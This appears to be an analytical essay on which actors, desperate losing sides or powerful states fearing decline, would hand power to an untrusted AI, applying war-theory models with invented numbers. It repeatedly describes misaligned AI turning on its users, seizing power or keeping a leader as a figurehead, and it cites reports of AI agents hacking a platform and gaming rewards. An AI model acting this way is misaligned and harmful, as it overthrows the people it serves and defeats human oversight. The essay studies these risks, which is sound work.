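# Who would gamble on an untrusted AI: losing sides or powerful states that fear decline

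## The question, and what would make either answer right

Enlisting an untrusted artificial intelligence (AI) system means giving it real power, resources or freedom of action to beat human rivals, despite serious doubts about whether it will act as intended. A government might let such a system run its air defences, an insurgent movement might let one plan its operations, and a company might let one run the research on its next product. If the system then works against its user, the user may be unable to take the power back, which AI risk researchers call loss of control.

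The question of who would gamble on an untrusted AI has two main answers. One is weak actors that are already losing a conflict and have little left to protect. The other is powerful states and companies that hold the best systems and fear that a rival will overtake them.

### Terms

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how this can happen. Developers train systems partly by rewarding behaviour they want, and a capable system may find an unintended way to get the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system's real goal may become clear only when it is in use. Such a system could harm people without being hostile to them, by using up things they need as it pursues its goal.

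An AI is untrusted if its user has serious, unresolved doubts about it, whether or not those doubts are correct. Misalignment, by contrast, depends on the system itself. A general who hands power to an AI may distrust it and find that it obeys perfectly, or trust it and find that it doesn't.

Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, and a frontrunner is a state or developer that has them. Relative decline is a fall in a state's power compared with its rivals, which can happen even as the state grows richer and better armed.

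Much of the fear concerns systems more capable than today's. Rendall and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence as AI far beyond that. Some analysts expect that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are unsure that such a lead is possible, because the leading state would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level, which is technically very demanding. But they point out that rival governments may act on their fear of such a lead even if it is mistaken.

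### The two claims in their strongest form

The losing-side claim is that desperate actors would gamble on an untrusted AI because they have little to lose. A government whose front is collapsing expects to fall if it refuses the AI, and it would also fall if it accepted and the AI turned on it. A small chance of rescue may then justify the handover, at least for the people in charge, who do not count the harm to everyone else.

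*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes most of the ways war could lead a state to gamble on an untrusted AI, although it compares small wars with great-power wars rather than losers with winners. Long wars create time pressure and scarcity, which encourage states to deploy a system before anyone has made it safe. Wars also drain a state of administrators and officers, which makes AI attractive as a replacement. To replace them, the AI needs what the paper calls affordances: access to information, the ability to issue commands, and permission to act without approval. The loss of staff also leaves fewer people who could notice that something is wrong. If outsiders notice, there may be nobody with the jurisdiction or safe access to shut the system down. One can add that a misaligned AI might itself seek out governments with little to lose.

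Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and raise a serious objection to it. War could make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, since a failure in battle can be devastating. If a safe system is nearly as fast and performs nearly as well, there is little pressure to accept an unsafe one. They are also unsure whether small wars add any pressure beyond that of ordinary AI competition.

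The strong-state claim starts from the fact that the frontrunners have the best AI systems, and nobody can hand power to a system they do not have. Fear of losing their lead could also push them to take risks, even though having a great deal to lose might otherwise make them cautious. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from other analysts that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI leaders facing a similar dilemma, in which slowing down risks falling behind and pressing ahead risks losing control. Their decision to continue despite their doubts is close to the thinking that the strong-state claim requires. It is weaker evidence of what they would do in an emergency. The same executives and researchers are asking governments and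 rivals to impose restraint on the whole field, which a leader determined to win whatever the risk would be unlikely to do.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are self-defeating. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and put survival first, the United States might have reason to race. But Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions imply a race would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. A state that accepted the whole argument would hold back. The strong-state claim therefore depends on leaders who fear a rival more than the AI, or who see no way to stop the rival except by building superintelligence first.

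Both claims may describe real people correctly. They conflict only over which group adds more to the total danger.

### Four kinds of actor

"Weak" and "strong" are too coarse for this comparison, because much of the interesting behaviour may come from actors that are neither.

A **losing side** is a government, army or movement that expects defeat in a conflict already under way. It has a deadline and will usually have no advanced AI of its own.

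A **trailing power** is a strong state that is behind in AI but can do great harm by other means, above all with nuclear weapons. It particularly worries that a rival could destroy its nuclear forces, or cut their communications, before it could retaliate. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that the states most willing to tolerate risky automation would be those with significant concerns about their ability to strike back. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), this is because faster and stealthier weapons shorten the time to respond, and an automated system can help ensure retaliation after an attack has crippled the chain of command.

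A **close second** in AI has capable systems and a plausible hope of catching up. Patell and Guest mention in passing that foreign governments alarmed by American progress might develop and deploy AI more and more recklessly to keep pace. They are mainly concerned that these governments might instead attack the leading country while there is still time.

A **frontrunner that fears decline** is ahead today but doubts it will stay ahead. Few actors fit this description. Ferguson (2026), a historian, describes two AI races in a Hoover Institution working paper, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. For a company, enlisting an AI it doesn't trust could mean letting the system build its own successor, without any military use.

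These descriptions overlap, since a nuclear power stuck in a bad war could be both a losing side and a trailing power. Rendall and colleagues write that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to "weaker states that are losing ground", which partly fits both claims. Counting every such state as support for one claim or the other would settle the dispute by definition, so it is better to keep the trailing power and the close second separate.

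### Factors to multiply

For any one kind of actor, the expected number of disasters is roughly

N × c × e × t

where N is the number of such actors, c is the chance that one of them has a system capable enough to matter, e is the chance that it enlists that system despite its doubts, and t is the chance that the system then turns on its user and succeeds. Each chance assumes that the steps before it have happened. In particular, e describes what an actor would do with a capable system in hand, which for most losing sides is hypothetical.

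Kempkey and colleagues multiply factors of this kind for terrorism (attempt rate × success rate × severity) and for escalation to great-power war. They decline to do so for loss of control because they think the evidence is too thin and the result would be falsely precise. Their caution is justified. All the numbers below are invented, and they serve only to show how easily the order of the two claims can change.

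| Actor (all numbers invented) | Enlists (e) | Has a capable system (c) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing side | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Frontrunner | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Losing side, with wider access | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Frontrunner, alarmed by that wider access | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

In the first two rows, the losing side is ten times as willing to gamble as the frontrunner but contributes a third as much danger, because it rarely has an AI capable enough to gamble on. The frontrunner's access is also below 1, because even the best system may not be capable enough. If the losing side's access rises from 0.02 to 0.2, as in the third row, it contributes more danger than the frontrunner, 0.1 against 0.03. With these numbers, the two sides contribute equal danger when the losing side's access is 0.06.

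In the last row, access might widen because of open-weight models, AI models whose parameters anyone can download and run. But their spread would also shrink the frontrunner's lead, which may make it more willing to take risks. If its willingness rises to 0.2, it comes out ahead again. Kempkey and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap. The spread of AI capabilities drives several of their pathways at once, so an analyst who treats them as separate may count the same cause more than once.

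The products so far are for single actors. If there are ten losing sides and three frontrunners, with the chances in the first two rows, the totals are nearly equal, at 0.10 for the losing sides and 0.09 for the frontrunners. Differences in t could make them unequal again. A frontier system in a rich country may be better able to defeat its users than an older one running on whatever hardware a collapsing army can find, though the army may be worse at catching its system. If t is 0.1 for the frontrunners and 0.02 for the losing sides, the totals become 0.009 for the frontrunners and 0.002 for the losing sides.

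The nuclear case does not fit the scheme neatly. Horowitz and colleagues note that nuclear operations have for decades used older rule-based software, which follows if-then instructions written by people. Such software has no goals that could lead it to turn on anyone, but it performs badly in situations its designers did not foresee, and a malfunction could be catastrophic if it controls a launch. How capable a system must be to matter therefore depends on what its user connects it to.

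### Evidence for each factor

The number of actors is the easiest factor to estimate. Kempkey and colleagues report that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its data begin in 1946. That is a high starting estimate for the number of losing sides, since many wars are stalemates in which neither side expects defeat. The powerful actors Ferguson describes are a handful of companies and two superpowers.

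Access is also partly measurable. Researchers can test which systems reach a given level of ability, identify who owns them, and track how long it takes before everyone else has access to something comparable. Nobody can yet measure how capable a system must be to change the course of a war. Kempkey and colleagues make all their conclusions about loss of control conditional on access but do not forecast when access will come, so they leave open the factor that decided the order in the table.

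Most of the relevant research concerns willingness to enlist. Formal models can show when a gamble is worth taking, and so whether fear of defeat or of decline should make a decision-maker more or less likely to gamble, but not by how much. Experiments record real choices, usually by individuals over modest sums. Statistics on wars cover leaders who had their offices and sometimes their lives at stake, but their gambles were mostly offensives and escalations, which have no aims of their own, as an untrusted AI might. Historical cases allow a close look at motives, but historians write more about states that gambled than about states that declined quietly. The conduct of today's AI companies is the most direct evidence on frontrunners, but only at present levels of danger. War games can place people in a crisis that has never occurred, but the players don't face the real consequences of their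 decisions.

The evidence is weakest on the chance that a system would turn on its user and succeed. Rendall and colleagues argue that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing August 2026 investigations into the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. That bears on whether a system might turn on its user, but much less on whether it could defeat a state. They also report a 2023 survey, but it measured only AI researchers' opinions, which were divided. Forty percent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

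### Misplaced confidence

Desperation and fear of decline both explain why a user would override doubts about an AI, but many users may have no doubts. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) lists reasons why people might voluntarily set a powerful AI free, and he lists confidence in the AI's safety separately from desperate circumstances and competitive pressure. Owners could also give up control without deciding to. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it.

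Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, just as they think the long absence of nuclear war has bred complacency about deterrence. They mention a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Horowitz and colleagues worry about automation bias, the tendency of human operators to surrender their judgment to a machine, in a nuclear crisis. But they expected risk-averse government bureaucracies to be slow to adopt machine learning for such tasks.

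If confidence is the main cause of reckless use, then neither claim identifies the main danger, because both concern systems that the actor doesn't trust. Whether an actor's systems have behaved well so far would also matter more than whether it is winning or losing. Frontrunners might accumulate the most false reassurance because they have the most systems in use. But confidence and gambling are hard to tell apart in practice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* observes that selfish incentives may lead actors to adopt AI for an advantage over competitors. People who need a system to work also have a motive to believe that it will. The best sign of a gamble would be a written record, from before the handover, of doubts that the decision-makers understood and set aside.

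## Why losing sides gamble: the formal models

The claim that losing sides would gamble on an untrusted AI rests on what political scientists call gambling for resurrection, which means taking a bad bet because it is the only remaining chance of avoiding ruin. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) derived the idea from a formal model of a head of state and the public he serves.

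The public wants to deter leaders from being too passive or too aggressive. But a leader knows far more than the public does about a foreign conflict, so the public cannot judge whether his decision to fight was sensible when he made it. Because it can see only how the war turned out, it has to keep leaders whose wars end well and remove those whose wars end badly.

This rule has two drawbacks. The public will sometimes remove a competent leader who made the best possible decision in a difficult case. Although the threat of removal discourages leaders from starting reckless wars, it also gives them a reason to continue failing ones. A public that knew everything the leader knew would end such a war, but the leader continues it because the public would remove him if he stopped.

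### A worked example

Suppose a war can end anywhere between 0 (total defeat) and 100 (total victory), and the public will remove the leader if the result is below 50. The leader cares only about staying in office, which is worth 1 to him, while losing office is worth 0. He can settle now for 40, or launch a last offensive that has a 20% chance of ending the war at 70 and an 80% chance of ending it at 10.

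| Choice (all numbers invented) | Country's payoff | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Settle now | 40 | 0 |
| Offensive succeeds (20%) | 70 | 1 |
| Offensive fails (80%) | 10 | 0 |
| Offensive on average | 22 | 0.2 |

The offensive leaves the country 18 points worse off on average, but the leader prefers it. The fall from 40 to 10 would be a disaster for the country but would not hurt him, since he loses office either way. He would prefer the offensive even if its chance of success were 1%.

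Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders may gamble even when nobody is hiding any information. In their model, the problem is that a leader's supporters cannot commit themselves to keeping him after a bad result. They also replace the sharp cut-off at 50 with a probability. Each of n supporters backs the leader with probability s, which rises as the war goes better, and he stays in office if more than half of them back him. His chance of staying is approximately

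Φ[√n(s − ½)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat for terrible outcomes and for excellent ones but steep in between. If there are 200 supporters and s is the war's result divided by 100, a settlement at 40 gives the leader about an 8% chance of staying in office. An even bet between 10 and 70 has the same average result for the country, but it raises his chance to about 50%.

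The same curve discourages a leader who is doing well from gambling. At 60 he has a 92% chance of staying, and an even bet between 30 and 90 would cut it to about 50%. The same person would gamble when losing and play safe when winning, even with no taste for risk. His choice depends on whether the expected result is bad enough for him to lose his support, which can happen in a powerful state as well as a weak one.

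### Punishment after small and large defeats

In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) distinguishes three fates for a defeated leader: staying in power, losing power, and losing power and also being exiled, imprisoned or killed. The likelihood of each depends on the type of regime and the size of the defeat.

Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) uses this idea to explain how wars end. A war can end only when neither side demands more than the other is willing to give up. As a country learns that it is likely to lose, it should normally lower its demands. Goemans argues that moderately repressive regimes, which exclude much of the population from power, often refuse to. Their leaders expect severe punishment at home for even a moderate defeat, so they gain little by settling to avoid a worse one. They may even raise their demands, because they need greater spoils to reward the public for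 its sacrifices.

Democratic leaders and full dictators have more reason to stop early. A democratic leader may lose office after a small defeat but can usually expect to go home safely. A dictator may be able to keep power through repression, but a disastrous defeat could allow his enemies at home to overthrow him. The table below gives each leader the same choice between a small defeat and a gamble with a 20% chance of victory and an 80% chance of disaster. Staying in power after a victory is worth 100 and death is worth 0.

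| Leader (all numbers invented) | Small defeat | Disaster | Gamble on average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 50 | 30 | 44 | Settles |
| Full dictator | 80 | 0 | 20 | Settles |
| Leader of a moderately repressive regime | 5 | 0 | 20 | Gambles |

The democrat refuses the gamble because a disaster would be worse for him than a small defeat. If both outcomes were worth 50 to him, the gamble would be worth 60 and he would take it. He would then be in the same position as Downs and Rocke's leader. The two theories therefore disagree about democracies because they differ on how much worse a large defeat is for the leader than a small one.

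Regime type does little to explain how insurgent movements behave, but a leader's responsibility for the war may have a similar effect. Prorok studied rebel and government leaders in civil wars between 1980 and 2010 and found that leaders responsible for a war were more likely to be punished if it went badly, and that their responsibility made concessions less likely.

Goemans and Fey find the same reasoning in Germany's decision, on 9 January 1917, to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. German leaders thought they would probably lose a long war. They were also unwilling to share power with the working classes, so they needed territory and reparations to compensate the public. British leaders could offer political reform instead, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate.

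The submarine campaign might force Britain to negotiate before American help arrived, but it would probably also bring the United States into the war. Field Marshal Hindenburg accepted this the day before the decision, writing, "We count upon war with America". When Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked what position he expected to be in by autumn without the submarines.

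Goemans and Fey chose this case for its great historical importance, and they acknowledge that it cannot replace a test on many wars. The case does provide written evidence, from before the decision, that leaders understood a grave risk and took it anyway. However, the danger came from a foreign enemy, not from the submarines themselves.

### How an AI changes the gamble

None of these models was about AI, so applying them to it is an argument by analogy, and the analogy has a weakness. A gamble for resurrection appeals to a leader who already expects the worst outcome he could suffer, because failure would leave him no worse off. A failed offensive usually doesn't make that worst outcome any worse, but an AI that turned on its user could, for example by killing a leader who would otherwise have gone into exile. Goemans and Fey come close to this point when they suggest that leaders who fall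 after a total defeat may face a dramatically worse fate than those who fall after a moderate one, but they leave the matter to later research.

Suppose the last offensive in the worked example relies on an untrusted AI, and the 80% chance of failure now consists of a 50% chance of ordinary defeat and a 30% chance that the AI seizes power, which is worth 0 to the country. The country's average payoff falls from 22 to 19. The leader's payoff stays at 0.2 because he cares only about office and so, unlike most real people, sees an AI takeover as just another way of losing his job.

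A better model gives the AI takeover its own value. Let W be the value to the leader of keeping power, D the value of his fate if he is defeated, and A the value of his fate if the AI turns on him. Let p be the chance that the AI rescues him and q the chance that it turns on him. If it does neither, he is defeated just as he would have been without it. He then does better by enlisting the AI when

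p(W − D) > q(D − A)

The left side is his expected gain from a rescue, and the right side is his expected loss from the AI turning on him. Suppose W is 100, A is 0 because the AI would kill him, and the AI has a 20% chance of saving him (p) and a 40% chance of turning on him (q). A leader who expects prison or execution, with D at 5, compares a gain of 19 with a loss of 2 and enlists the AI. He would enlist it even if the AI were almost 19 times as likely to turn on him as to save him. A leader who expects a safe retirement, with D at 50, compares a gain of 10 with a loss of 20 and refuses. A dictator who expects to survive the defeat, with D at 80, also refuses.

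The claim that losing sides gamble therefore applies only to losing leaders who expect defeat to bring death or something close to it. Goemans's theory suggests that such leaders are most common in moderately repressive regimes. Some rebel commanders probably also fit this description, but most democratic leaders do not.

Even a leader who expects to die may have more to lose, because he may care about his family, followers or country, which could survive an ordinary defeat but not an AI takeover. If D is 0 and he values their survival as highly as his own hold on power, A is −100, and he should enlist the AI only if it is more likely to save him than to turn on him.

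But an AI takeover could be better for the leader than defeat. A misaligned AI that still needed a human government might keep him in place as a figurehead. If he expects to be executed after a defeat, he might therefore enlist the AI even if he were certain that it would take power from him.

Leaders with more to lose could still gamble if they discount the risk from the AI. The leader with a safe retirement refuses when he thinks the AI has a 40% chance of turning on him, but he would accept at 10%, since his expected loss would fall from 20 to 5. He might also give the danger less weight because it seems years away, while the enemy could reach the capital next month.

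### Subordinates, deterrence and a way out

These models assume that the state carries out whatever the leader chooses. But he needs officers, ministers and engineers to hand power to an AI, and they may expect a different fate from his. A colonel who could keep his pension under a settlement has little reason to risk death to save the president. Such people can also remove the leader. Sudduth, in *Who punishes the leader?*, finds that in civil wars, members of the ruling coalition are more likely to attempt coups against leaders who are not to blame for the war.

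Subordinates may also push for the gamble. In 1917 the German military wanted the submarine campaign, which Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had long resisted. A member of parliament wrote in his diary that Bethmann Hollweg would soon lose his post unless he gave in. An AI handover might likewise begin with a general staff that has more to fear from defeat than the head of government does.

Outside powers could try to deter the handover by threatening to punish it. Goemans and Fey note that Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1915 and again in March 1916, and backed down both times after protests and threats from neutral countries, especially the United States. By January 1917, the prospect of war with America no longer deterred it. One explanation is that threats stop working once leaders expect ruin. If so, outside powers would do better to keep such leaders from getting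 the AI system or the computers it needs.

They could also offer him exile. Debs and Goemans (2010) argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders make concessions more readily when losing office has milder consequences. In the AI example, the leader who expects prison or execution gets an average of 22 from enlisting the AI (20 from the chance of rescue and 2 from the chance of ordinary defeat). A guaranteed exile worth 50, or even 25, would be better for him.

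The winning side may still refuse to offer such an exit. When the winner makes the offer in Goemans and Fey's model, it concedes enough to prevent the gamble only if the war's result matters more to its own supporters than to the loser's. Otherwise the concessions needed are too large, and it prefers to let the loser gamble. Goemans and Fey argue that Britain did this in the winter of 1916–17, when its leaders knew about the submarine threat and still demanded terms that they knew Germany would reject. An AI gamble should give the winner more reason to make concessions than the model implies, because the model assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain, whereas a misaligned AI that defeated its user could threaten both.

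The loser also has to believe the offer. In February 1918, as Goemans recounts, Russia's new Bolshevik government tried to leave the war by refusing to fight. Germany resumed its advance, and when the Bolsheviks accepted its terms, it issued harsher ones. A leader promised a safe exile might reasonably fear that the terms will likewise get worse after accepting.

Reiter's *How Wars End* (2010) treats such distrust as one of two main influences on whether countries settle or fight on. This matters for AI because the public, like its leader, may want to gamble if it expects the enemy to break any settlement and destroy the country. Giving the public more information or more control over the government would then not prevent a handover. Goemans and Fey reject this explanation for Germany in 1917. They point out that German leaders were willing to restore Belgium under certain conditions, even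 though this would have made Germany harder to defend.

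## Why strong states fear decline: preventive war and power transition theory

A state that is still strong may also distrust a settlement because it expects its rival to outgrow it and then demand more. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself to keep it. Commitment problems are the main explanation of why a rational state might start a preventive war, a war begun now to avoid fighting or bargaining from a weaker position later.

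Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys things both sides value, some division of the stake should always leave both better off than fighting. He finds two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. They may hide their strength or bluff about their resolve, so that each misjudges what the other would accept. Or they may agree about everything, including who would probably win, but be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

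### The bargain over time

In each period of Fearon's model, two states divide a stake, such as influence over a region. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake forever.

Suppose the declining state would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ in any later period. The whole stake is worth 1 per period, c is what a war would cost the declining state, and d is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. The declining state fights now if

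p₁/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, p₂/(1 − d) − c)

The left side is what fighting now is worth to the declining state. Holding the whole stake forever is worth 1/(1 − d) today, so the value of fighting is that amount times the state's chance of winning, minus the cost of the war.

The right side is the value of the best peace the declining state can get. The 1 is the whole stake for one period, the most the rising state can hand over now. From the next period on, the rising state will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is what the declining state could expect from fighting at its new, worse odds. It might promise more, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. The "max" keeps the declining state's later share from falling below 0, since the rising state cannot take more than the whole stake. Multiplying by d converts that later value into today's terms.

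If d is 0.9, holding the whole stake forever is worth 10. In the table, the declining state has a 70% chance of winning now.

| Later chance of winning (p₂) | Cost of war (c) | War now | Best peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 6 | 2.8 | Fights |
| 0.69 | 1 | 6 | 6.31 | Keeps the peace |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | Keeps the peace |

In the first row, war now is worth 7 − 1 = 6. Peace is worth 1 now plus 0.9 × (3 − 1) later, or 2.8. The second row has almost no decline, so peace is slightly better. The third row resembles a confrontation between two nuclear powers, where even a likely victory isn't worth the losses. With a fall from 70% to 30%, the declining state no longer wants to fight once its losses from war would exceed 6.

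Fearon's shorter version of the inequality leaves out the limit on what the rising state can take. With a war cost of 7, it implies that the rising state would demand 1.4 times the whole stake, so it wrongly predicts a war in the third row.

The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, though it doesn't expect the rival to attack. It needn't think the rival is especially greedy or hostile, because any state in that position would be tempted to use its new strength. Better intelligence or a friendlier government on the other side would therefore not remove the problem.

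### Sudden and gradual decline

Whether decline leads to war in this model depends on how quickly it happens. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 70% to 30% in ten steps of four points each, with the cost of war still at 1. Applying the same inequality at each step shows that the declining state never fights. The rising state can make up for each small loss with a concession no larger than the stake, starting with 96% of it in the first period. If the whole fall happened at once, the rising state would have to hand over more than four times the stake in a single period to make up for it.

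Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, puts this in a general form. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what would be left over if each side received as much as it could get by fighting. If war destroys a share f of everything at stake, and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state fights when

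Δ(1 − f) > f

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the fall has to be more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no fall is large enough. Powell's version is more demanding than Fearon's because the cost of war grows with the stake. In Fearon's version the cost is a fixed sum, which becomes trivial beside a stake that lasts for ever.

Powell finds a domestic problem similar to the one in Goemans and Fey's model. A ruling faction may choose war to stay in power, even when a settlement would leave the country better off, because its opponents cannot commit to sharing, once in office, what the country saves by avoiding war.

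Military power can change suddenly when a rival crosses a threshold. In *Preventive War*, Levy gives the acquisition of nuclear weapons as the clearest example, and mentions Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. He adds that a fast shift leaves the declining state less time to rearm, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival. The theory might apply to AI because a rival about to obtain a far more capable system resembles one about to cross such a threshold, unlike a rival that gains a little each year from better software.

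### Who starts the war

In power transition theory, which Organski set out in 1958 and developed with Kugler in 1980, the rising state has the motive to attack, not the declining one. The dominant state keeps the peace because the existing order suits it. A rising state that had little say in that order is dissatisfied with its status and rewards. The danger comes during the power transition, when the rising state matches the dominant one in power and can fight for what it wants.

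Copeland (2000) objects that a rising state should wait. If its power is still growing, it can get what it wants later, whether security or prestige, with a better chance of victory and fewer losses. Levy reaches the same conclusion from psychology in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), arguing that people who expect a nearly certain gain tend to avoid gambles that could lose them that gain.

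Copeland argues instead that a dominant military power in decline is the state most likely to start a major war. If there are several great powers, it needs a large military advantage before attacking, because the others may combine against it. If there are only two, it may attack when it is about as strong as its rival, and sometimes even when it is weaker. War becomes more likely if its leaders think the decline will be deep and unstoppable.

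He argues that German leaders started both world wars only after they saw Germany's decline coming, and that declining powers also brought on the seven major wars before 1900 that he examines. This is good evidence against the idea that rising powers are usually the ones that attack. It is weaker evidence that decline is dangerous, because a list of major wars leaves out the declining powers that stayed at peace.

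Germany also shows how the same war can support both theories. Organski and Kugler compared Germany with Britain, which it had overtaken by 1913, so they saw it as a rising state. But German leaders worried about Russia's growth and expected Germany to decline relative to Russia. Scholars disagree about which side Gilpin's 1981 theory of hegemonic war supports. Copeland groups Gilpin with Organski, while Levy says that preventive logic is central to Gilpin's theory.

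A rising state may have reasons not to wait. Fearon suggests it might fight to prove that it is stronger than others realise. It might also expect a preventive attack and try to strike first. Both sides can also believe that waiting will weaken their position. Levy suggests the Franco-Prussian War as an example, in which France feared Prussia's rise and Prussia worried about reforms to the French army.

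The dispute affects whether the actor most likely to gamble on an untrusted AI seems to be a close second that has nearly caught up with the leader, like Organski's dissatisfied riser, or a frontrunner that expects to lose its lead, like Copeland's declining power. If the competition is mainly between the United States and China, Copeland's argument about two-power systems could apply to either, since even the weaker side may act if it thinks its position will only get worse.

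### Powers past their peak

Brands and Beckley combine elements of both theories. In *China Is a Declining Power* (2021), they reject the conventional story of a rising challenger and a declining leader, and argue that the United States should prepare for a major war because China's rise is ending. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Beckley claims that countries whose rise is ending have been the most dangerous kind over the past 150 years. Long, fast growth gives them the means to challenge other states, and a lasting slowdown then gives them a motive to expand abroad to restore growth.

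This differs from Copeland's theory because the decline can be mainly relative to what a country expected. A country whose growth falls from 10% to 5% may still be gaining on a rival that grows at 2%, but more slowly than its leaders had planned for, and they may fear that the gains will soon stop. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley adds that past rising powers that slowed down became more repressive at home as well as more aggressive abroad.

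Critics dispute both Brands and Beckley's use of history and their claim that China is peaking. A review in Responsible Statecraft (2022) welcomes their attention to the possibility that China may be levelling off, but objects that their warning about war rests on an analogy with the years before 1914 and 1941. Brands and Beckley also treat ancient Athens as a peaking power, although Thucydides, the main source for the Peloponnesian War, doesn't describe it that way. APARC's *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power* accepts that China's population will shrink, but predicts that China will still have at worst the world's third-largest economy, and more likely the second-largest.

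The most useful suggestion, from Noahpinion's *Book Review*, is to test the peaking-power argument on a large set of past conflicts alongside the rival claim about rising powers. Beckley's 2023 article partly does this by examining 150 years of slowdowns. But "aggression" covers much more than great-power war, and a country that seizes colonies or bullies its neighbours is not necessarily risking its own destruction. For AI, the argument would matter most if a state close behind the leader came to believe it would never catch up.

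### Enlistment as a substitute for preventive war

All these theories are about war, and nuclear weapons have made war between major powers far more destructive. Levy's 1987 article cites an estimate by Betts that the likelihood of preventive war had been "close to zero" for most of the nuclear age. But states still want to avoid decline. In the third row of Fearon's example, the declining state keeps the peace and gets nothing after the first period. Such a state would look for some other way to stop its decline.

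One option for a state that fears decline is to give power to an AI it does not trust. The AI might speed up weapons research, revive the economy or run the armed forces more effectively, without the state having to attack anyone. Patell and Guest come close to this idea in a passing remark about reckless deployment, but they do not develop it. Theories of preventive war do not prove the idea, which depends on several further assumptions.

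For fear of decline to motivate a gamble on an AI, decline must harm the state even when war is too costly to fight. Nuclear weapons discourage preventive war, but they should also make decline less frightening, because a rival gains less from being able to win a war it cannot risk fighting. Fearon's model leaves this out, since the rising state makes every offer and its own war costs never limit its demands. Even in that model, if the cost of war is 7, an AI that restored the declining state's chance of winning to 70% would gain it nothing, because its threat to fight would still not be credible. The AI would have to help in some other way, perhaps by strengthening the economy or protecting the state's nuclear forces against a rival's AI.

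Powell describes another pressure, the cost of keeping up. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of indefinitely deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". An AI that made deterrence cheaper could appeal to a state that would otherwise face ruinous expense to keep its position.

The expected gain must also outweigh the expected loss, as it must for a losing leader. Suppose a successful AI would let the declining state keep 70% of the stake forever, which is worth 7. An AI takeover is worth −50, because the state would lose far more than the disputed stake. The AI has a 50% chance of success, and if it neither succeeds nor takes over, the decline continues as before.

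| What the state expects without the AI (all numbers invented) | Value | Highest acceptable chance that the AI turns on it |
|---|---|---|
| An alliance or a deal limits its losses | 4 | About 3% |
| The rival takes the whole stake after one period | 1 | About 6% |
| The rival threatens its survival | −40 | 50%, the most possible here |

In the middle row, the state enlists the AI only if the AI is at least 8.5 times as likely to succeed as to turn on the state. The losing leader who expected prison or execution would have accepted far worse odds. But a state in ordinary decline still has a great deal to lose, because it keeps its territory, its government and most of its wealth even if its rival dominates the region.

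In the last row, however, the powerful state behaves much like the losing leader. Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean threatening another country's survival with an AI advantage. Leaders who expect to be trampled have little reason to refuse a dangerous AI. The case for worrying about strong states therefore depends heavily on whether their leaders believe losing the AI race means ruin or only a smaller role in the world.

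Elected leaders might be more tempted to enlist an untrusted AI than to start a preventive war. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, found that authoritarian leaders of declining states had preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one. Levy thinks that "never" is too strong but that democracies may well be more reluctant, partly because elected leaders suffer the political damage from a war themselves, while the harm from waiting can fall on their successors. An untrusted AI may help the leader who enlists it and turn on a later government, so the same electoral incentives might favor enlisting it.

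The argument also applies to weaker states. Levy says they rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals because they would probably lose. But enlisting an AI requires access to a capable system, not a strong army, and a weak state might obtain that access.

### New commitment problems

A declining state that enlists an AI because war would do it too much harm could bring on a war anyway. If the AI would suddenly restore that state's power, its rival would become the one facing decline and would have a motive to attack before the system is ready.

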